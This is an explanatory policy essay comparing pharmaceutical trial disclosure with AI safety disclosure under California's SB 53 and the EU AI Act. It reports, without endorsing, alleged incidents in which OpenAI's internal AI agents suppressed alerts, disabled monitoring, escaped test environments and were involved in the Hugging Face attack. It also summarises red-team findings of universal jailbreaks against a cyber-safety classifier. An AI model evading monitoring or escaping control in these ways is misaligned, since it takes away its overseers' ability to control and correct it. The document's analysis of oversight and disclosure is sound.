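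Europe went further and made the filings themselves public. The EMA announced in 2010 that it intended to publish companies' study reports after deciding on a drug, and it adopted Policy 0070 in 2014 to do so. Under the policy, it publishes clinical reports from applications that it approved or refused, or that the company withdrew. Companies may propose redacting commercially confidential passages, but the agency decides whether to accept each redaction. California does not make that decision for documents under SB 53. The first reports appeared in October 2016. The EMA suspended publication for most drugs in late 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume it in 2023.

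Reporting has improved, at least for antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals reported all of them as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as failures, six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive headline result. Journals therefore reported 47% of the failed trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials; the team's first paper counted 3 of 36.) The effect size was 0.29 in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. When the team included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved,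 the inflation disappeared.

Registration seems to have helped. Of the 30 trials the team lists, 22 have a registry number, and all 22 were published in some form. The six unpublished trials are among the eight without a number. This doesn't prove that registration made the difference, because five of the six tested the same drug, and its developers may have had other reasons for not publishing. Turner and his colleagues think policy changes played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of the improvement anyway. They also note that enforcement of the 2007 law has been lax and that more than $5 billion in accrued fines has not been collected.

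### Did companies tell regulators less?

If confidentiality makes companies candid, these reforms should have made their filings less complete, since failures reported to the regulator were now more likely to become public. The 2022 comparison can't test this directly because it measures journals against the FDA's files, which it treats as the full truth. If a company had begun to tell the FDA less, the comparison would not show it.

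The FDA's files on the two newest drugs, both approved in 2013, contain 14 trials, five of which failed. This suggests that companies were still reporting failures to the FDA years after the 2007 law. The failure rate is lower than for the older drugs, about half of whose trials failed, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that the newer trials were better designed. Public registration also makes it harder to hide a trial from the regulator, because an official can compare the application with the registry.

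Policy 0070 would be a better test, because it made public the kind of document that companies used to file in confidence. The regulators who supported opening the files do not seem to have worried much that companies would become less candid. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), who worked at the EMA and three national agencies, agreed that trial data should not count as commercially confidential. Their reservations were about breaches of patients' privacy, careless or self-interested reanalyses that could cause health scares, and misuse by competitors. They did not list a loss of candor, although they had more to lose from it than anyone.

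The record fits the candor argument in one respect. The FDA saw failed trials that doctors did not, and it judged Tamiflu more soundly than agencies that relied on the published article. But confidentiality does not explain why the companies told the agency so much. They had to register trials before knowing the results, they could not sell the drug without the agency's approval, and FDA statisticians would check their data. Those requirements would probably have produced nearly the same filings even if the companies had known every page would become public.

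The FDA's better information protected doctors and patients from drugs that did not work at all, but because they could not see that information, they still overestimated the drugs that did work. Governments bought Tamiflu for benefits that the FDA had said were unproven. Outsiders who eventually obtained trial data also found important safety information. Doshi and colleagues write that public disclosure of unpublished results was critical to uncovering evidence of harm to the heart from the diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA had issued warnings about heart risks in 2001, but the drug stayed on the European market until the EMA suspended it in 2010.

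### Approval and protocols in AI

AI regulators lack most of what made the FDA's files reliable, most importantly the power to withhold approval. A drug company with an incomplete application earns nothing from the drug until it supplies the missing evidence, while an AI developer can release a model in the EU or California without anyone's approval. The EU's AI Office can demand missing evidence and eventually restrict a model, but by then the model may have millions of users.

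AI developers also do not have to register their safety tests in advance. A company could try ten ways of getting a model to help with a cyberattack, find that three succeed, decide afterward that those three setups were unrealistic, and report only the other seven. The Code of Practice requires all relevant results, but no official would have a list of the ten planned tests to compare with the report. Turner and his colleagues caught this maneuver in 11 journal articles only because the FDA had the original protocols. Without such a record, a confidential file on an AI model could be as selective as a journal article.

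Delay also does more damage with AI models than with drugs. The Tamiflu that patients took in 2014 was the same molecule Roche had tested in the 1990s, so the old reports were still useful when they came out. If a report on an AI model came out fifteen years late, it would describe a product that nobody uses. It could show whether the developer had been honest, but it couldn't help anyone decide whether to rely on the model.

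Outsiders are better off with AI than with drugs in one respect. Few could afford to repeat a drug trial with hundreds of patients, but a university group can rerun many safety tests on a released model.

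## What is lost when outsiders cannot see the safety evidence?

Outsiders can use a system card to rerun a test, look for mistakes in the company's method, compare the card with a rival's, and check whether the company kept the promises in its published framework. Journalists, customers and legislators mostly rely on the people who do this work. If the evidence went only to a regulator, outsiders could still test a released model, but they would have no published result to compare with their own.

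### Rerunning the tests

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems, so the gap does not necessarily mean that OpenAI misreported its result. But customers were not getting the version OpenAI had tested, and they found this out because OpenAI had published a score that someone else could check.

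Companies' system cards differ in how much of this they allow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released that February, includes three tests of hacking ability. One uses publicly available hacking challenges, though OpenAI chose which ones to include. Another, CVE-Bench, is a public benchmark in which the model tries to break into web applications. The third, Cyber Range, simulates a whole network, and OpenAI built it for its own use.

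For CVE-Bench, OpenAI gives the version, the type of instructions and the number of attempts, and says it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, which OpenAI treats as a possible sign that the new model is more consistent. But with three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, too few to show much. OpenAI did not rate the model on this gap alone, so the rating may well be right. Still, a reader given only a summary that called the model "slightly more consistent" could not have calculated how small the gap was.

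Outsiders cannot repeat the Cyber Range tests or the biology tests that OpenAI and its partners wrote and never published. OpenAI has to keep the test questions out of training data, so a regulator with access to them could do more with these tests than the public can.

Outside testers also depend on companies not to shut them out. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, known as a safe harbor, as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose.

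### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could not show that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. The framework requires extra safeguards for such models, including safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping those safeguards, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

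OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Outsiders can use the card to judge that reply. In it, OpenAI says it lacks robust tests for long-range autonomy and used substitutes, such as TerminalBench. It also says it monitors internal use of its models only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked autonomy, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. This is a criticism of OpenAI's method as well as its compliance, and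 OpenAI's disclosures support it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was ambiguous, the Midas Project makes a strong case that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the card released with the model. That does not settle whether the law required the safeguards.

No official has publicly settled the question either. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By the end of September, it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and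 Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

The Hugging Face attack revived the argument in July. The framework defines a "Critical" level for models that can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models in the attack had reached this level, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). OpenAI did not answer her specific questions about this but promised a technical report.

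Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed with those experts based on a plain reading of the framework, but conceded that its wording left room for dispute about how severe the flaws a model exploits must be. He also pointed out that the models had clearly shown long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February defense. But these models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong in February.

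If OpenAI had sent the February card only to Cal OES, the Midas Project would have known what OpenAI had promised but not how it had tested for autonomy or monitored internal use. An official might have noticed the same problem, but outsiders could not have known whether anyone had.

### Late and missing cards

Outsiders can also see when a card is missing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said it had waited because it did not yet consider the model a finished product, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a 2024 international commitment to be open about its safety testing.

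xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. They worked for its competitors, so they were not neutral, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. xAI published one in August.

The criticism may have influenced xAI, though the company might have been planning to publish anyway. If the filing had been confidential, outsiders would have had nothing to criticize, because only the AI Office and the developer know whether a Model Report arrived on time.

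### Comparing companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to compare what companies disclose. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored major developers out of 100, based on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computation and how people use the models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about training data and computation, which matches the gaps in the public cards of OpenAI and Google.

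The fall alone does not show that companies published less, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also added indicators, made several of the old ones harder to satisfy, and scored 13 companies, including four for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI).

The newcomers cannot account for the whole fall. Even if all four had scored 14, the lowest score in the index, the other nine would have averaged at most about 52, still below 58. But the 58 came from a somewhat different group of companies, and the harder indicators might explain the rest of the fall. These averages therefore do not fully justify the title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. A better comparison would score the same companies in both years on the indicators that did not change.

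The index also depends partly on companies' cooperation, because the 2024 edition used information that developers supplied directly. Mamirov and colleagues scored only what anyone could find online, and rated xAI among the more complete, at around 80%. The two studies measure different things, and one used language models as graders, but a buyer who saw only one of the scores could badly misjudge xAI.

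Public scores may still encourage disclosure. The eight developers that the researchers scored in both the first and second editions improved by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one. Some of the improvement came from companies answering the researchers' questions, which suggests that they had been withholding information they could safely share.

### One company's cards before and after August 2025

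The December 2025 edition is the latest that Stanford lists. It came out four months after the EU duties began and eight months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it says little about what those rules changed. Successive cards from one company provide a more direct comparison. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists how it had revised its cyber tests over the previous ten months:

| Card | Date | Cyber rating | Main change to the cyber tests |
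|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Added Cyber Range |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Below High | Newer hacking challenges; trivial ones removed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High | More Cyber Range scenarios |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High | More Cyber Range scenarios |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, as a precaution | More Cyber Range scenarios |

The tests became more demanding, but OpenAI was already revising them before the EU duties began on August 2, 2025. Its rapidly improving models gave it another reason to continue. OpenAI predicted in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card that its models would soon reach the High level. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, published the next year, has a long section on cyber safeguards because that model was the first to receive the rating. SB 53 had also taken effect a month before that card. The EU rules may have contributed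 to these changes, but none can be confidently attributed to them.

More demanding tests also make the cards harder to compare. OpenAI used to report results on hacking challenges at high school, college and professional level, but by February 2026 it reported only the professional ones. This is sensible if every model now passes the easier challenges. However, a reader following progress over several years has to combine results from different tests, and a company could use a similar change to hide a decline. A regulator could ask for the new model's results on the old test.

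### How much readers can learn from a card

Companies choose what goes into their cards, and the cards help sell the models. OpenAI introduces GPT-5.3-Codex as "the most capable agentic coding model to date" and shows only a subset of its tests for harmful content. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar imbalance in ordinary model cards. It compared ten cards for models on sharing platforms with published AI ethics guidelines. All ten explained the quality of the data, training process or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model, but none described how the developer would keep checking its accuracy.

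Mamirov and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards they examined included evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Most of these cards are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The sample shows what developers tend to leave out when nobody requires more, but the largest companies may leave out different things.

Publishing more could also help attackers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex summarizes an internal report on the model's cyber safeguards, leaving out details that attackers might use. The summary still reports that testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the program that screens for dangerous cyber requests, and found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and another 14 that worked on at least four. In a separate exercise, they found 132 cases in which the program failed to block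 something it should have.

OpenAI concluded that getting past this program takes a high level of effort, and the first figures, about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, seem to support that. But the same card reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. It needed only one message and succeeded on about 78% of the requests OpenAI supplied when allowed 200 attempts. The two tests are not identical, and OpenAI has other safeguards that might catch an attacker. Still, readers can see that skilled people got through far more quickly than the average suggests, and OpenAI was able to publish this without explaining how to do it. The security argument supports withholding the jailbreak itself but is much weaker for withholding the failure rates.

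Few people have the knowledge to follow the safety evidence. According to Mamirov and colleagues, users have no practical way to judge whether documentation is accurate, and civil society groups can identify only the most obvious gaps. But one competent reader can explain a problem to thousands of others. The February dispute reached *Fortune*'s readers because a small watchdog group had noticed something and a reporter could ask OpenAI about it.

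Customers can also use a system card without understanding most of it. A company that tests its clients' computer security would want to know how often OpenAI's monitor flags legitimate work as an attack. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about one in four of the responses it flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. OpenAI accepts false alarms so that it misses fewer dangerous requests, but the security company might reasonably choose another model or apply for OpenAI's program for trusted users.

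### When a filing takes the card's place

Outsiders lose very little when a company sends officials a confidential filing in addition to publishing a system card, and the officials get details that would be unsafe to publish. OpenAI's internal safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex worked in roughly this way, although its reader was the company's own safety group instead of a regulator. Outsiders lose much more when a confidential filing replaces a public document.

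So far, OpenAI has not used its new duties to regulators as a reason to stop publishing cards for its main models. Its card for Astra, released after the AI Office and Cal OES had both begun receiving filings, is one of its most detailed. But OpenAI published long cards before any law required them, and stopping would attract attention. A company that had never published much and now has to file a Model Report would be a better test of whether confidential filing replaces publication.

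The public summaries under Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice could provide such a test, but it is hard to tell which companies have published one. A company could present its ordinary system card as the summary, or publish none. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card as a summary of its internal report, not of a Model Report. Unless companies label their summaries, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company published its card to follow the measure or would have published it anyway.

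California is a clearer example of replacement, because confidential summaries for Cal OES replaced assessments of internal use that large developers would have had to publish. The Hugging Face attack came from internal use, which ordinary system cards cover least. Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own reports and independent reviews that OpenAI allowed.

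Officials have used these public documents too. A group of Republican state attorneys general said the publicly reported facts could support legal claims, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. When California sued OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's report in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

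This gives companies a reason to publish less, as the candor argument predicts. But OpenAI published its October findings after California had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, so the risk of being sued did not stop it in that case.

California seems to have obtained less than it wanted through the confidential route. The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little publicly available information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, and no court has ruled on the dispute. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI was substituting public statements for confidential answers, whereas critics of confidential filings usually fear that companies will substitute those filings for public disclosure.

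According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which it had not disclosed in those public statements. The public learned the figure only because the state sued and included it in the complaint.

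## What happens if the confidential and public accounts disagree?

A developer that describes the same model differently to officials and to the public has not necessarily broken any law. The two accounts can disagree in three ways:

- Contradiction: the company tells the regulator that a model sometimes disables its monitoring, and tells the public that it never does.
- Misleading omission: the company publishes nine safety tests that the model passed and leaves out a tenth, reported only to the regulator, that it failed. Every published sentence is true, but readers will draw the wrong conclusion.
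- Difference in detail: the company gives the regulator exact failure rates and transcripts, and tells the public that the model fails occasionally.

Contradictions and misleading omissions can create liability, but a difference in detail usually can't, because the EU and California both designed their rules to produce such differences.

### One risk, two ratings

Suppose a large frontier developer sends Cal OES an internal-use summary that rates one risk "moderate and rising". The risk is that its model will escape the company's control and carry out a major cyberattack. In the same week, the company releases the model with a system card that rates the same risk "low".

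The company might have an innocent explanation. Its engineers may use the model without the filters that protect the public version, so the two ratings could describe different versions of it. The ratings could also use different scales, or the summary could include a forecast that the card leaves out.

The filter explanation is the most plausible, because SB 53 gives the two documents different subjects. But it works only if readers can tell that "low" applies to the filtered product. If the card also discusses the company's internal use of the model, as OpenAI's card for Astra does, an unqualified "low" would be hard to defend. If no explanation holds, one of the ratings is wrong.

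Several laws might apply:

| Law | Statements it covers | Who enforces it | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk | California Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information given to the Commission | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Claims that affect customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders, with penalties for breaking them |
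| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Claims that affect consumers | National authorities and courts | Orders and fines under national law |
| US securities law | Statements to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages and penalties |

### SB 53's rule on false statements

In section 22757.12(e), SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids a large developer to mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. The California Legislature did not specify who must receive such a statement.

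The rule most likely covers both documents. It appears in the same section as the duty to send summaries to Cal OES, and elsewhere in that section the Legislature used "publish" when it meant only public documents. The Legislature also asked courts to interpret the law liberally. A company could argue that the law concerns only public statements because its title includes "transparency", but that reading would leave the company free to deceive the agency that receives its filings, which the Legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

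The good-faith exception protects a statement only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the employee who wrote "low" in the card had never seen the summary. The employee may have been honest, but a court could still ask whether the company acted reasonably in publishing a risk rating without checking it against the one it was sending to the state that week. The exception would also matter in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous.

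SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its section on penalties names only large developers. A start-up that lied about its model's catastrophic risk would violate SB 53 without owing the $1 million penalty, although the state might be able to sue it under another law.

### Article 101 of the AI Act

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the same maximum fine as the table above. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

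In the example, the summary went to California, so Article 101 does not apply to it. But the Commission could then formally request the company's current risk assessment. Replying with the card's rating of "low" would be misleading if the company's staff had rated the same risk "moderate and rising". A reply containing the full assessment would be accurate but would leave the card uncorrected.

The outcome is less clear if the false rating is in a Model Report, which companies deliver without a request. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as failure to answer a formal request, so a company could argue that the clause covers only replies to such requests. The Commission could answer that a misleading report also shows a failure to assess systemic risk properly, which is separately punishable under Article 101. The Commission's argument seems strong enough that companies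 shouldn't rely on theirs.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

### What customers can rely on

The AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's safety, so the card's "low" falls mainly under consumer law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's longstanding policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive.

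The FTC would have to show that the rating mattered to customers, and few people read a system card before they subscribe to a chatbot. The case would be easier to make if the company had repeated "low risk" in its advertising, or if the buyer was a small firm choosing a model to run its computer systems. Even then, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It normally obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

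The EU directive also covers false statements and misleading omissions if they are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision he or she would not otherwise have made. The directive protects only consumers, so a company that builds a product on the model would have to rely on its contract, on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses, or on a complaint to the AI Office.

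### What investors can rely on

Investors have a stronger claim, but its strength depends on what the company said. The leading case is *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in April 2024. One of Macquarie's businesses stored heavy fuel oil, and investors complained that the company had not warned them about a coming international limit on sulfur in ship fuel. The Court held that private investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements to investors, even if another rule required disclosure. They can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what the company left out.

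If the card contained no rating, leaving out the internal rating of "moderate and rising" would probably be a pure omission. Once the company writes "low", however, leaving it out could make that statement misleading. Calling "low" an opinion might not protect the company, because the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A recent, higher internal rating looks like such a fact.

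A company that sells shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter rule. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement, the document that describes the company to buyers. Buyers can sue if the statement contains a false claim or leaves out a material fact that the company was required to include, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. *Macquarie* did not change this, and the Court contrasted section 11 with the rule at issue in that case.

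Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026. It could raise $100 billion or more from its share offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. If a misleading statement about risk inflated the share price by 1%, buyers in a $100 billion offering would lose about $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

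A registration statement also gives outsiders a third account to compare with the other two. Companies have good reason to emphasize risks in it, since a clear warning makes it harder for investors to complain later. Anthropic warned in its amended statement of November 10 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). That would not by itself contradict a system card that calls the risk low, because an unlikely event can still be ruinous, but someone who read only the card might get a very different impression.

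### How anyone would find out

Company employees are the people most likely to notice a disagreement. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has violated SB 53. A misleading rating is a violation, so an employee who has read both documents could report the difference without proving that the model is dangerous.

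An employee who alleges retaliation only has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. This protection does not cover telling a journalist, and it may not cover communications staff who helped write the system card. Other California employees have a more general right to report lawbreaking to the government.

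Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter a great deal in court, because a board that has read a complaint about the word "low" can't easily claim that the company published that word in good faith.

In the EU, the AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors. They can anonymously submit reports in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Downstream providers have a separate channel, but they must sign their complaints and give reasons. The Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so an ordinary reader can't use it to report a card they suspect is misleading.

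Officials could also notice a disagreement, since anyone at Cal OES with access to the summary can compare it with the public card. Comparing the summary with the company's Model Report would be harder, because SB 53 has no provision for sending summaries to other governments. The AI Office can share what it has with regulators outside the EU, but only under a suitable confidentiality agreement.

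The last route is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act does not block discovery, because the Act preserves litigants' discovery rights. A plaintiff also doesn't need the agency's copy, because the company has the summary and the assessment behind it.

The company could still ask the judge to let only the other side's lawyers see the documents, or claim privilege for its own lawyers' advice. Cal OES could also resist handing over its copy if keeping it secret served the public better than disclosing it. The public might therefore never see documents that determined the outcome of a case.

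Plaintiffs in a federal securities class action also normally get no discovery until the judge has decided whether their complaint is strong enough to proceed. They would need some evidence of the contradiction before they could demand the document that proves it, and that evidence usually comes from an employee, a leak or a government investigation.

### The Paxil case

All three had a part in the dispute over Paxil, GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant. By 2001 the company had tested the drug on depressed children or teenagers in three trials. In Study 329, the best known, 275 teenagers took Paxil, an older antidepressant or a placebo, and Paxil did no better than placebo on either primary outcome. The other two trials also failed to show that it worked.

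As early as 1998, the company's staff advised in an internal document that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug's effectiveness had not been demonstrated, and set out to limit the commercial damage from the results.

The company helped prepare a 2001 journal article on Study 329 that gave doctors a different account. The article called Paxil "generally well tolerated and effective" for depressed adolescents. Eleven of the 93 patients on Paxil had serious adverse events, compared with two of 87 on placebo, but the article attributed only one of the eleven, a headache, to the drug. A company memo told sales staff that Paxil showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. The FDA had not approved the drug for anyone under 18, but doctors could still prescribe it to them, and wrote about two million such prescriptions in the United States in 2002.

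GlaxoSmithKline submitted the three trials to the FDA in 2002, and the agency agreed that they had failed to show a benefit in depression and that there was no point in describing them on the label. The FDA therefore knew that the trials had failed while many doctors were relying on an article with the opposite message. In 2003, after the company supplied further data on suicidal behavior, British regulators and then the FDA warned against giving Paxil to depressed children.

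The *Canadian Medical Association Journal* reported on the leaked 1998 document in early 2004. That June, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for "repeated and persistent fraud". He used a state law against business fraud and did not have to show that the company had deceived the FDA. He argued that it had published the favorable account and concealed the rest. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing and settled in August for $2.5 million, much less than the roughly $55 million it had earned in 2002 from prescriptions for young people. More importantly, it promised to publish summaries of its trials.

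The federal government did not resolve its case until July 2012, when GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and paid $3 billion to settle these and several civil claims, which also involved other drugs. One charge concerned its promotion of Paxil for children. Prosecutors said the company had helped publish a misleading article on Study 329 while withholding the other two trials. Another charge concerned its confidential reports to the FDA, which had left out required safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia.

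In Britain, investigators spent more than four years on whether the company should have told the regulator about the risks to children sooner. The government announced in 2008 that the company would not be prosecuted because the law had not clearly required it to do so. California could have a similar problem with internal-use summaries, which have no required contents. The ban on misleading statements would help only if a developer had written something misleading.

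### AI cases and inquiries up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have publicly accused an AI developer of giving one account in a confidential filing and a different one in a system card. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, comes closest. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. Much as in the Paxil case, the claim is that public statements differed from what happened inside the company.

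The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which isn't limited to catastrophic risk, and a company that misleads many customers may commit many violations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published.

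Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, each in its own courts. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, self-harm and violence. Florida had filed a similar case in June. Because these suits concern a product's effects on its users, they would test how courts treat public safety claims but might not involve a confidential filing.

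The FTC's inquiry could let its staff directly compare what Anthropic and OpenAI told customers with what the companies knew. A senior official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for records of safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

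Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that the FTC followed up on October 26 by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that the inquiry also includes METR. By early November the agency had taken no formal action against either developer. In its application to list its shares, Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

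In November, Public Citizen and three other private groups also sued, asking a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs write that the defendants "have been frank", and their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. These warnings include Anthropic's statement about insurance and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly".

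### Better cards or weaker filings

The company in the example could make its documents agree by changing the card to "moderate and rising", changing the summary to "low", or removing the rating from both. Many lawyers would consider removal the safest choice, because SB 53 does not require a rating in either document and silence is safer than a half-truth under *Macquarie*. The Public Citizen complaint gives companies another reason to say less about danger.

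Changing only the summary would be riskier. If the staff's assessment still rated the risk "moderate and rising", the company would have made the same misleading statement to the state and to the public, and the match between the two documents would not protect it. It would also have to weaken the assessment, by testing less or writing less down, which would be harder to prove in court and worse for safety.

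How companies respond probably depends on whether the regulator can get the assessment. In Europe, the AI Office can demand it, and companies can be fined under Article 101 for incomplete answers, so they have little to gain from a weak filing. They are more likely to make the public card vaguer, or to improve it if customers and investors expect a rating. In California, Cal OES has no express power to demand the assessment, so companies could easily make the filing vaguer instead. The Attorney General can subpoena the assessment, but needs a reason to investigate first.

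Securities law creates the strongest pressure for a franker public account, because a company selling shares can be liable for omitting required warnings. But that pressure depends on the risk being important to investors. A danger that falls mostly on other people and would cost the company little might not have to appear in a registration statement.

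## How can regulators get detail without closing the evidence to the public?

Several designs lie between a file that only officials can read and a public document. Under most of them, a third party sees the detail, or everyone sees it at a later date. They treat different kinds of information very differently.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a regulator three facts on January 10. The first is that its new model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is a trade secret. The second is that attackers got past the model's biology filter in 6 of 20 test attempts. Engineers need two months to fix the filter, so publishing this result would help attackers until the fix is ready in March. The third is that the staff who monitor the company's internal AI agents judge the risk of an agent escaping control to be "moderate and rising". Publishing that judgment would embarrass the company but would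 not teach anyone how to cause harm.

The table shows what people other than the company and its regulator would learn if each design worked as intended.

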